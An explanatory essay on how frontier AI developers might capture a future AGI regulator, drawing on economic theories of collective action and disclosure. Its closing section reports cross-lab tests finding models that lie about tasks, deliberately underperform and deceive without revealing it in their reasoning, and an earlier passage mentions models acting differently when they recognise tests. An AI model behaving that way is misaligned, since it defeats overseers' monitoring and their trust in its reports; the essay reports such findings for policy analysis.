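# Rivalry among frontier AI developers and the capture of their regulator

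## What regulatory capture is, and why the small number of AI developers matters

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry steers rules or enforcement to its own benefit and against the public interest. Social scientists have studied it since the economist George Stigler's 1971 work, mostly in older industries such as finance, tobacco and pharmaceuticals. Artificial intelligence is a newer and unusual case. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies, known as frontier developers, compete for customers, staff and computing power, and since 2024 they have also argued publicly about what the law should require of them. Theories of capture differ on whether such rivalry protects a regulator or makes it easier to capture.

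The disagreement matters most for a regulator that does not yet exist, a public body with power over the development and release of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human ability across most tasks. Such a body would depend heavily on the companies it oversaw to learn what their systems can do.

### Capture and ordinary lobbying

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, define regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. A bad law that legislators wrote with no help from companies is therefore not capture. Lobbying isn't capture either if the resulting law is good or if the lobbying fails. Wei and colleagues call some industry participation desirable, because firms have technical knowledge that officials lack.

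The public-interest condition separates capture from ordinary lobbying, but it is hard to apply. Wei and colleagues asked policy experts what AI regulation should achieve and got 14 distinct goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of 17 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven. So people who agree about who lobbied whom can still disagree about whether capture took place. Companies exploit this ambiguity, and some of the loudest accusations of capture in AI policy come from firms and investors that stand to gain from them.

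In public debate about AI, "capture" is usually used in Stigler's narrower sense, in which established firms support strict rules, such as licences, to keep newcomers out. The definition above also covers cases where companies get rules weakened, delayed or left unenforced.

Companies can gain influence through campaign donations, and officials may go easy on a firm that could later hire them. Two of the experts independently mentioned Cédric O, a former French official who joined the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the European Union's AI Act that would have exempted the company. Another expert expected more people to move between government and industry once agencies have AI rules to interpret, because how an agency reads a single line could decide whether a company survives.

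Control of information is subtler, because it can work even on an official who wants nothing from the industry. An honest official with little direct knowledge of the technology decides based on what companies choose to show. Companies can withhold test results, publicise only flattering uses, overwhelm an agency with documents, or establish early on which risks count as important. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies like to fight over technical details, and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics.

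Officials can also come to see matters as the industry does because they admire the people in it or move in the same circles. The literature calls this cultural capture. None of the experts thought regulators identified with the AI industry as some financial regulators had with banks, but several described politicians who wanted to be close to celebrated chief executives. Many thought no targeted remedy would do much about cultural capture.

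Competition between companies should affect these three differently. A rival may well be able to correct a misleading claim about what a model can do, but it has little reason to correct an outlook that it shares. A second company with jobs to offer adds to the temptation for officials.

### The frontier developers and the bodies that oversee them

Few companies develop frontier AI. At the end of September 2026, President Trump signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight with six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Nvidia is included mainly because it makes the chips the others depend on, and SpaceX because it owns xAI. In July, Representative Jay Obernolte sponsored the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill on advanced AI. Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor,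 described the bill's targets as a "handful of companies" (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*).

These companies know a good deal that officials do not, including what went into the training data, how a model behaved in internal tests, what went wrong before release, and what the models still in development can do. Companies can also disclose less as their models improve. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed noted that OpenAI published less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, at a time when other developers still commonly released such details.

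The main federal AI body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a division of the Commerce Department that tests advanced models. It is now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because a September order told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, one director lasted a few days in April and the next a few months. The center has had no permanent head since, and it has stopped publishing its assessments of AI systems.

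Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites an earlier report by the news site The Information of a plan to move three senior officials to the White House. Critics fear that the White House could soften the center's findings to please the industry. Others think that closeness to the president might bring the center money and standing. Developers do not always want a weak examiner. OpenAI, for example, has asked policymakers to give the center more money and standing.

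The center relies largely on developers' consent. The administration finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but did not release it, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Under the September accord, the companies agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. This adds an outside check, but a firm that depends on developers for its fees is also open to capture, and Wei and colleagues list private auditors among the bodies at risk. The vice president has stated a preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

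The states hold most of the binding power. California's attorney general can seek civil penalties from developers that break the state's 2025 law on frontier AI transparency, and New York's attorney general has a similar role under that state's 2025 law. These offices enforce the laws after a breach. They do not run laboratories for testing models, and neither law requires developers to get their approval before releasing a model.

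No AGI regulator exists at either level, although Congress has begun to consider something close to one. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) count three serious bills in *The strongest AI bills yet*, all of which would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. None is law, but they think one of these, which would require a licence before release, would in effect formalise what the administration already does. If they are right, officials already have considerable informal power over releases, and outsiders have few ways to tell in whose interest they use it.

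### What seventeen policy experts feared

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each in January and February 2024, before the public fight over SB 1047, California's bill on frontier AI safety. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and researchers, six with people from American civil society, and four with people from European and British organisations. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. They asked each expert what AI regulation was for and what the companies wanted, then showed them a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most at the time.

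Most of the experts feared that capture would leave AI with weak rules or none. They mentioned exemptions for particular companies, duties placed on businesses that use a model rather than on its developer, and self-regulation in place of law. Some feared rules that would serve one public goal at the expense of others. Only three discussed the use of AI policy to affect competition, and two of those played it down. One reasoned that developers had no market position to defend because their products were not yet commercially successful, a premise that no longer holds. The other made the more durable argument that regulatory barriers to entry hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars.

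Experts named agenda-setting more often than any other channel, in 15 of the 17 interviews. It means influencing which problems and solutions policymakers discuss, for instance by claiming that any rule would help China in an AI race. Advocacy, meaning direct contact through meetings, dinners and briefings, came up in 13 interviews. Academic capture, in which industry money and computing power shape what researchers study, came up in ten, and information management, the selective release and withholding of facts, in nine. The social and intellectual status of industry figures and influence over the media each came up in seven. Donations and gifts came up in only four.

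These are counts of what a small group of experts thought important. Wei and colleagues did not sample at random, and experts given a list tend to pick from it. The ranking is still informative because the channels near the top have more to do with ideas and information than with money. Most of the experts did not believe US policy on general-purpose AI was captured at the time, but they worried about where the existing level of influence might lead.

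An expert at a technical research organisation called "industry consensus" by far the biggest channel of influence, because governments so often defer to it. Trade associations, which lobby for many companies at once, can create the impression of consensus. A congressional staffer said they generally lobbied against any rules for general-purpose AI. Yet Wei and colleagues also report that companies want different and sometimes opposite things. If deference to consensus is the main way companies influence governments, open disagreement among the leading developers should weaken that influence.

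### Capture in the news

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) develops a list of 27 mechanisms of capture, then applies it to 100 news articles. The mechanisms fall into five categories: direct influence on policy, influence over markets, evasion of the law, influence over knowledge and public debate, and conflicts of interest such as the revolving door. Twenty-five of the articles came from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters stories sampled from three periods around the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act.

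Two team members separately read each article and marked the capture mechanisms they saw. Their choices matched exactly for 21 articles, overlapped in part for 44 and had nothing in common for 35. They then discussed each difference and agreed on final labels. In total, they found 249 instances of capture mechanisms, 79 in the forum collection and 170 in the Reuters articles. Only 11 articles, all from Reuters, showed no capture mechanism. Nearly half of the 100 articles contained an argument that served to justify capture, most often that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) or amounts to red tape (15).

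The total of 249 deserves less weight than the effort behind it might suggest. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the forum articles and 3% of the Reuters ones, so the team's choice of articles had a very large effect on its findings. The low initial agreement between readers shows how much judgement went into the labels. The list is also broader than the definition of Wei and colleagues, because it includes companies that disregard copyright or privacy law, which may be serious misconduct even if no policymaker was influenced. The study is most useful as a catalogue of tactics, since Birhane and colleagues say they measured neither how much capture occurs nor what causes it.

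It also treats the handful of companies that build and deploy large-scale AI, which the team calls "Big AI", largely as a single force. The team recorded mechanisms, justifications and supporting passages, but did not systematically record whether the companies in a story wanted the same thing.

### Two predictions about a small, divided industry

One line of theory holds that the main danger is the small number of developers. A thousand firms find it hard to lobby together because each gains more by leaving the work to the others, which economists call a collective-action problem. Six firms can coordinate more easily. Each has enough at stake to pay for lobbying even if the rest do not, and each can see who isn't contributing. On this view, their competition for customers changes little, since companies that compete for sales can still want the same things from government. They should combine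 easily against a regulator, and a regulator that depends on them for its knowledge should expect to hear the same account from all of them.

The opposite prediction is that rivalry among developers makes capture harder, because it gives officials competing sources of information and keeps the industry from presenting a united front. Each developer understands the technology well enough to spot a rival's false or incomplete claim, and often has a motive to point it out. When developers take different sides on a bill, as they did on SB 1047, legislators can no longer treat opposition as the consensus of experts, and they can quote one leading company against another. On this view, having few developers helps the regulator, because any company that breaks with the others is easy to notice and has the expertise to be taken seriously.

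Both predictions combine three questions that can have different answers. The first is whether rivals inform the regulator, meaning that it learns something new that it can check. Developers could argue in public for months while all of them kept their test records private. The second is whether rivals block rules or allow them. A split among developers may let a bill pass without teaching anyone anything about the technology, and a well-informed regulator may still lose to a united lobby. The third is whether the resulting rules serve the public. A company may support a law because it burdens competitors more, and two feuding companies may both be content with a law that requires little of either. Whether capture has occurred depends only on the third question, which is the hardest to answer from a record of who supported which bill.

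## Why a few large firms should find it easy to act together

The expectation that a handful of developers will act together against a regulator goes back to the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Olson argued, contrary to what many political scientists of the time assumed, that people with a common interest often would not organise to pursue it, and that small groups were the main exception.

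### What each firm gains and what it pays

Olson's argument has three premises. The first is that a policy benefits every firm in the industry alike. If an industry defeats a rule, no firm has to obey it, including the firms that didn't help. Olson called a benefit that nobody can withhold from a member of the group a collective good. The second premise is that contributing is costly, and the third is that a firm contributes only if its own share of the gain exceeds the cost. A firm may therefore want a campaign to succeed but leave others to pay for it, which economists call free riding.

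Olson also put the condition in algebra. Let G be the industry's total gain, F the fraction that goes to one firm, and C the cost of the campaign. That firm would pay for the whole campaign itself if F × G > C, or equivalently F > C/G.

Suppose a rule would cost an industry $400 million and a campaign to stop it would cost $60 million, so the ratio of cost to total gain, C/G, is 0.15. With four equal firms, each firm's share of the gain, F, is 0.25, or $100 million. Any one of them could pay for the whole campaign and still come out $40 million ahead. With 400 equal firms, F is 0.0025 and each saves only $1 million, so none would pay for the campaign, even though it would leave the industry as a whole $340 million better off. A firm would still gain by paying for the campaign alone if there were six equal firms, each saving about $67 million, but not if there were seven, each saving about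 $57 million.

Seven firms could still split the bill, at less than $9 million each. Olson thought the outcome in groups of this intermediate size was unpredictable. Each firm would notice if another refused to pay, so they may be able to negotiate a deal. Split among the 400 firms, the bill would be only $150,000 each, but one missing contribution would hardly affect the campaign, so each firm has a reason not to pay.

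The number of firms matters less than it seems from this example, which holds the total cost of the rule at $400 million, so that adding firms shrinks each one's stake. If the rule cost every firm $100 million however many there were, any one of the 400 would fund the campaign alone. A large firm that stood to lose $100 million would also fund it, even if the other 300 firms in the industry were small and stood to lose only $1 million each. The campaign depends on whether at least one firm has a large enough stake, and frontier developers are likely to have one.

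Even in a small group, each firm would rather that another paid. If one of the four firms pays for the lobbying, it ends up with $40 million, while a free rider ends up with $100 million. Olson expected the firm with the most at stake to pay more than its share. Small groups also tend to spend less than would benefit them most as a group. A firm acting alone receives a quarter of what its lobbying saves the industry, so it stops once another $1 million of spending would save the industry less than $4 million. Agreeing to share costs in proportion to their gains solves both problems.

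Olson explained why firms that compete for customers can still act together politically. Firms that try to keep prices up are dividing a limited amount of sales, so one that refuses to cooperate can take business from the rest and wreck the arrangement. But when firms seek a lower tax or the defeat of a rule, one firm's benefit doesn't reduce another's, so they welcome every ally, and their campaign can survive if a few stay out. Olson was describing firms that stay out, however, and his explanation doesn't cover a developer that campaigns for the other side.

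### Stigler's market for regulation

Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) applied this kind of reasoning to regulators and argued that, as a rule, regulation is "acquired by the industry". The state can tax, forbid and compel, and an industry can profit when those powers are used on its behalf. Stigler listed four things that industries seek: subsidies, barriers to new competitors, restrictions on substitute products, and fixed prices. In his account, political parties supply these in return for votes and resources, such as donations and campaign workers.

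The public loses by these deals and could in principle vote them down. Stigler attributes its failure to do so to a collective-action problem among voters. By his figure, American quotas on imported oil cost consumers $5 billion or more a year, but each consumer paid too little to have a reason to study oil policy, while the oil companies had a strong reason to. A politician who refused favours to ten large industries would face a well-funded effort from each to elect somebody else.

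Stigler's best evidence concerned trucks. In the early 1930s trucks were taking freight from the railways, and every American state limited their size and weight. Stigler compared the limits in 48 states and found they were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where the average railway haul was longer (trucks competed mainly on short ones), and where more of the roads were good. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits on four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway. A second test, on when states began to license occupations such as barbers and dentists, gave weak results, with more than half of the estimated effects statistically insignificant.

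Stigler was cautious about the claim that matters most for AI, that a more concentrated industry can put more resources into a campaign for legislation. He offered it in his article as a "plausible" conjecture and did not test it. Economists have since examined what companies spend on lobbying after they merge. ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, marked the article's fiftieth anniversary with an essay that lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. The article's thesis is about who benefits from regulation, and Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that it never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", despite its influence on the study of the subject.

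Stigler returned to free riding three years later in *Free Riders and Collective Action* (1974). He argued that firms in the same industry usually have unequal interests, which gives many of them a substantial reason to take part in joint efforts. One likely reason is that a firm that stays out has no say in what the campaign asks for. For instance, a developer that gives away its models would not want companies that sell access to theirs to negotiate the industry's position alone. On this view, differences among developers could draw more of them into a joint campaign, provided they still agree on its main aim.

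### When one of the four wants the rule

The example changes if one of the four firms would gain $50 million from the rule, perhaps because it already does what the rule requires and its competitors do not. The other three would still lose $100 million each. The first premise, that the policy benefits every firm alike, then fails. The other two premises still hold, and they explain why the firm that gains might spend up to $50 million to get the rule passed.

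The other three firms can still act together and win. Any one of them could still pay $60 million alone and come out ahead. The dissenter matters mainly because it can raise the cost of winning. Suppose its support for the rule raises the cost of stopping it to $120 million. No firm would now pay that alone, so the three would have to agree to pay $40 million each, which would still leave each of them $60 million better off. They would do better to give up only if the cost rose above $300 million.

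It is hard to know from theory how much a real dissenter raises the price. Stigler noted that the traits that make a group politically strong (many voters, wealth and ease of organisation) help its opponents just as much. Consumers have the votes but are weak opponents, because each has too little at stake to organise. A frontier developer is rich, expert and already organised, so it should count for much more than its $50 million. This is especially likely if governments defer to industry consensus as readily as one expert Wei and colleagues interviewed believed.

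### An industry that grows faster than the rules

Olson and Stigler mostly wrote about established industries. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, considers one that is still growing, and describes its regulation as a race. Policymakers cannot write good rules for AI until they know what harm it does, and they learn most of that by watching people use it. But wider use makes the industry bigger and so more politically powerful. By the time policymakers know which rules they want, they may no longer be able to impose them.

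Callander lists four sources of an industry's political power: the number of votes in the industry and its supply chain, the appeal of its message, its money, and where its voters live. In this account, market size does not turn directly into political power, and a company with enormous revenue but few employees may be weak on everything except money. Callander warns of the example of the cryptocurrency industry, which used the high valuations of its largest firms to become the biggest political donor in the 2024 American elections.

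A company that enters the market early also gains political influence early, and can lobby for technical standards that suit its own approach. Callander expects later entrants to copy that approach so that the leaders cannot use the standards against them. If so, competition would make developers' technology more similar, and probably also their views about what the law should require.

Callander's remedies include giving authority over AI to an independent agency, preferably a new one, early, before the industry is strong enough to shape it. Another is to keep the sources of political power in separate firms, for instance by dividing the part of the industry with the most money from the part with the most jobs and the most popular message. In Callander's best case, the industry is "fractured politically" and its firms reveal what they know as they lobby against each other.

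Callander's chapter is a short theoretical sketch that leaves open how fast the industry's opponents organise. Recent events suggest that they can be quick. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), started in 2025 to discourage AI regulation, with more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that it took in no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, while committees that favour AI safety had become a major source of campaign money. This fits Olson's view that a single industry is strongest on narrow questions where nobody else has organised, and loses much of that advantage once an issue divides the country.

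### Trade associations, a forum and a private standards body

Industries usually deal with free riding through trade associations, which share out the cost of lobbying and offer members benefits that outsiders don't get. Olson's examples included trade statistics, technical research and credit checks on customers. The American Medical Association had far too many members for Olson's small-group argument to apply, but it attracted doctors with its journals and help in malpractice suits, and could then use their dues to lobby. Trade associations can therefore bring thousands of smaller companies into the same campaign as the frontier AI developers.

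Associations also let a company oppose a bill without saying so. In a November 2025 comparison, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, found no position from Google itself on one California bill, only opposition from TechNet, an association that represents it. The institute also recorded that Meta had fought a New York bill through three affiliated groups. A silent member may have asked for the association's position, or may have argued against it and lost. Legislators who hear only from the association cannot tell which, and so may not learn that the industry is divided.

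The developers also have a narrower body, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. According to its *Our mission*, member firms fund it through fees and have representatives on its board, and it "does not engage in lobbying". Mark Fagan, who teaches public policy at Harvard, told Fortune (2023) that any attempt to influence policymaking can count as lobbying. He expected lawmakers to treat the forum cautiously but use its expertise.

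The Frontier Model Forum's most concrete joint project has a plausible public benefit. In March 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats to them, and worrying capabilities, according to the forum's *FMF Information-Sharing*. Sharing such warnings is not evidence of capture. But Olson observed that a group already organised for another purpose has done much of the work of organising. The forum's members have a staff, a board and a habit of meeting, which would all help if they ever wanted to oppose a regulator together.

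Three of the founders have since gone further. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory body. AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traces the idea to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, the body would be called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers. The brokers' regulator answers to a federal agency, but according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the AI body would start without government oversight, by early 2027 if all goes to plan.

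Three companies can set up a private standards body without waiting for the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* describes the general case, in which a subgroup may gain enough from its own contributions to go ahead while everyone else free rides. A private body could raise safety standards sooner than Congress would. It could also leave a future AGI regulator with a rulebook that three of the companies it regulates had written, and an understaffed agency would find it hard to write its own from scratch.

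### The European code of practice

While the European Union was drafting its AI Act, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta shared an interest in limiting the law's demands on their models, and they pressed for much the same result. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI argued against strict obligations for general-purpose models unless somebody adapted them for specific uses, Google DeepMind wanted the law to target applications instead, and Meta opposed strict obligations and also sought exemptions for open-source systems.

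The Act passed with obligations for general-purpose models, and the companies then had to decide how to comply. In July 2025 the EU published a voluntary code, written by independent experts, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies that sign can follow the code to show that they obey the Act, which gives them less paperwork and more legal certainty, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and demonstrate compliance "through other means", as the Commission's *General FAQ* puts it.

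The Commission lists 21 full signatories to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Google signed while warning about unintended consequences of the AI Act. The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reported that xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and complained that the copyright provisions were "clearly over-reach". Meta refused to sign, and the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* calls it the most notable company to have declined as of January 2026. The article adds that large Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek had not signed either.

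The rewards for signing the code go to the company that signs, so no company could free ride or needed a coalition, and the episode was not a failed attempt at joint action. It does bear on Olson's first premise, because companies that had resisted the same obligations valued the same terms differently. xAI's partial signature shows that these differences varied by chapter. The signatories have also set up a taskforce, chaired by the EU's AI Office, which gives them a new place to meet and discuss how to apply the code consistently.

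The developers agreed more easily in Washington. All five of the leading American ones, including Meta and xAI, signed the September 2026 accord with President Trump, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that developers were "moving together as one". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (2026) reports that the government announced no means of enforcing the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". The comparison with Europe is imperfect, since a company may find it harder to refuse its own president in person than to decline to sign a code in Brussels. But the European code is tied to a law that applies to Meta and xAI whether they sign or not, and its terms were specific enough for a company to object to one chapter and accept another.

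AI companies have continued to sign voluntary pledges, though the signatories differ each time. In November, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the French president's Paris Call for AI Safety, which promises shutdown mechanisms. A French safety group criticised it as toothless (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, 2026). In December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that accepted ten principles on responsible development negotiated in Britain (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, 2026).

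## When competing firms give a regulator better information

Olson and Stigler explained how companies get governments to do what they want. Since about 1980, other economists have asked how much a decision maker can learn from people with a stake in the decision. Their work is more favourable to rivalry, but only under conditions that AI developers may not meet.

Much of the economic research on this question concerns verifiable evidence, which is information a regulator can check once a company discloses it, such as safety test records. A company can withhold this evidence but cannot fake it. Economists have separate models for cheap talk, which is statements that take no money or effort to make and that nobody can check, such as a chief executive's assurance that a model is safe.

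### What a regulator can infer from silence

Suppose a developer knows how safe its model is on a scale from 1 (dangerous) to 5 (safe), can prove the score, and wants the regulator to believe the score is as high as possible. The regulator thinks all five scores are equally likely, so without evidence it might assume the average, 3. A developer with a 4 or a 5 will therefore show its proof. Once the regulator realises this, it concludes that a silent developer has a 1, 2 or 3, which average 2. A developer with a 3 then benefits from showing its proof, and after that so does one with a 2. In the end only developers with a 1 stay silent, so the regulator can infer that score from their silence.

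Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) applied this reasoning to a seller who knows a product's quality. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) examined the conventional wisdom that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant facts, and found that competition may be unnecessary if the decision maker is strategically sophisticated, knows which facts matter, and knows what the interested party wants. Such a regulator can assume the worst that is consistent with the evidence it has seen, so a company gains nothing by hiding what it knows.

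Each condition could fail for AI. A regulator that doesn't know models can behave differently when they recognise a test won't notice that a developer has left the subject out. A regulator that misjudges what the developer wants can't tell what "the worst" is, since a company that hopes for a defence contract may exaggerate what its model can do, while one that hopes to avoid testing may play it down. And a regulator that infers nothing from silence would keep assuming that developers with a 1 or a 2 have a 3.

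The argument also assumes that the developer has the evidence and that the regulator knows it does. A developer can avoid having the evidence by not running the test.

### When a second company helps

Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between interested parties is not generally enough if the regulator is unsophisticated or poorly informed. In two cases, however, competition can reduce or even remove the regulator's need for prior knowledge and sophistication.

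Competing firms can give a regulator better information when their interests are sufficiently opposed, so that whatever mistake the regulator is about to make, at least one firm that can prove the facts would prefer the right decision. Suppose a regulator is deciding how many months of testing developer A's model needs, from 0 to 12, and would choose 6 if it knew everything. A wants 0, and its rival B wants 12 because it would like to see A delayed. If the regulator leans towards 3, B shows its evidence of danger, and if it leans towards 9, A shows its evidence of safety. The regulator gets to 6 without having to work out what either firm's silence means.

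Now suppose the rule will apply to both companies and both want 0. If the regulator leans towards 9, both will supply evidence that this is too strict, but if it leans towards 3, neither will point out that this is too lenient. Even fierce competition for customers between A and B doesn't help, because their interests have to be opposed on the decision the regulator is making.

The other exception applies when the decision maker is trying to advance the welfare of the parties themselves. If it would choose an outcome that cannot be improved for one party without hurting another, any real mistake hurts at least one party, which then has a reason to speak up. An AGI regulator would act for the public, so this exception would help it only if somebody with access to the evidence spoke for the public. Milgrom and Roberts concluded that in all other settings the decision maker needs both competition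 and sophisticated scepticism.

Real evidence often falls between proof and cheap talk, because a company can fake it at some cost. In *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties*, Sanchirico argues that a legal system can still use such evidence if the cost of producing it depends on how the party behaved. For example, producing two years of detailed test logs costs little extra for a developer that ran the tests, but a lot for one that has to invent them. Sanchirico also argues that evidence nobody can falsify is unlikely to be the best choice, even when it is available.

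### Why opposed advocates search harder

Milgrom and Roberts assumed that the parties already had the evidence. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, asked who would look for it and gave a reason to prefer two partisans to one neutral expert.

A simple version of their model, with invented numbers, shows why. A regulator can tighten a rule, loosen it or leave it alone. An investigator can search for evidence for tightening, evidence for loosening, or both. Each search costs $1 million and succeeds 40% of the time. If both succeed, the findings cancel out and the rule stays as it is. The regulator can base an investigator's reward only on the final decision.

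If the regulator hires one neutral investigator, it has to make the reward depend on the rule changing, because paying for no change would reward doing nothing. But if the investigator finds evidence for both sides, the two discoveries can cancel out and the reward is lost. One search leads to a change 40% of the time, and two searches lead to a change 48% of the time (2 × 0.4 × 0.6). Because the second search adds only eight percentage points, the reward would have to be $12.5 million to cover that search's $1 million cost. The regulator would then expect to pay $6 million for $2 million of work. If each search succeeded half the time or more, no reward would be large enough to justify the second search. An investigator who found evidence for both sides would also be tempted to hide the evidence for one of them.

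With two advocates, one is paid only if the rule is tightened and the other only if it is loosened. An advocate who searches wins 24% of the time (0.4 × 0.6), and one who doesn't search never wins. A reward of about $4.2 million is enough to make each one search, and the regulator expects to pay $2 million in total, which equals the cost of the searches. Each advocate will still hide anything that helps the other side, but the other advocate is looking for it. *Partisan Advocates*, a later article in the *Bulletin of Economic Research*, allows payment for information as well as for the decision, and also finds that partisans cost less to hire than impartial agents.

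A regulator might not have to pay AI developers for evidence, since a company that proves a rival's model dangerous could win some of its customers. But that reward gives nobody a reason to look for a danger common to every developer's models. The theoretical model also assumes that the neutral expert cares only about the reward, which is probably unfair to many scientists at public testing bodies. Even so, a small public body cannot search everywhere, and a rival developer will often have a better idea of where to look.

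### Two developers and one possible hazard

In the safety-score example, the developer always had proof. Suppose instead that a model is hazardous with probability 0.3, and that its developer, A, has proof of its true state with probability 0.6. A shows the proof only if it is good news. Out of 100 such models, 70 are safe, and A proves this for 42 of them. It says nothing about the other 28 safe models, because it has no proof, or about any of the 30 hazardous ones. After silence, the chance that the model is hazardous is therefore

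0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.3 / 0.58 ≈ 52%.

A's silence still raises the chance of a hazard above the initial 30%, but it no longer proves there is one. The size of the increase depends on how often A has proof, which an ill-informed regulator doesn't know. If A had proof 90% of the time, silence would mean an 81% chance of a hazard, compared with 32% if A had proof 10% of the time.

Now suppose A has a rival, B. With probability 0.6, B independently has proof of whether A's model is hazardous, and it shows that proof only if the news is bad. B exposes 18 of the 30 hazardous models, or 60%. If both companies are silent, the chance that A's model is hazardous is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.28), or 30%.

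| Out of 100 models | A alone | A and B | A and B, but B's model has the same flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| A proves the model safe | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| B proves the model hazardous | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| Neither shows anything | 58 | 40 | 58 |
| Hazardous models among these | 30 | 12 | 30 |
| Chance of a hazard after silence | 52% | 30% | 52% |

With B present, the chance of a hazard after silence is the same as it was at the start. A regulator that naively treats silence as no news would therefore be right, though it would be badly wrong if A were the only firm. Opposed interests can in this way make up for a regulator's lack of sophistication. The chance stays exactly the same only because A and B are equally likely to have proof. If B had proof only 20% of the time, which may be more realistic for a company that has to study its rival from outside, the chance of a hazard after silence would be 46%.

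How much B helps the regulator depends on who has the burden of proof. A regulator that blocks every model its developer can't prove safe will allow the same 42 models whether or not it hears from B. A regulator that has to allow every model nobody can prove hazardous would allow all 30 hazardous models if it heard only from A, and 12 if it also heard from B. American state law is closer to the second case, since neither California nor New York requires approval before release.

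If B's own model has the same flaw, B may keep quiet, because exposing A would invite questions about B. The figure then goes back to 52%. A regulator that didn't know about the shared flaw would think that B had looked and found nothing, and would wrongly put the chance at 30%.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic came close to playing the roles of A and B. Each ran its own internal safety tests on the other's publicly released models, and both published their results on the same day in August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies switched off some of their models' external safeguards so that these would not interfere with the tests.

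OpenAI (2025) reported that its rival's Claude models were the best of the models tested at obeying a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. On factual questions without access to the web, however, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's o3 refused far less and, in a test about real people, gave more than twice as many fully correct answers, but it also made more things up. On a second set of factual questions, o3 and the Claude models had about the same ratio of right to wrong answers.

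OpenAI also tested for scheming, such as lying about a task or deliberately doing badly at it. It ran each of 13 simulated situations 100 times and found almost no difference between the two companies' models. But its researchers noticed that o3 usually wrote in its reasoning that it planned to lie, whereas Claude Opus 4 often deceived without writing that it planned to. This could matter to a regulator that hoped to catch deception by reading a model's reasoning.

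Anthropic's half of the exercise, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, found no egregious misalignment in any model. It rated o3 as better aligned than Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 on most measures. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did worse than comparable Claude models, particularly in being more willing to help with harmful requests. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), the three OpenAI models sometimes gave detailed instructions for making drugs.

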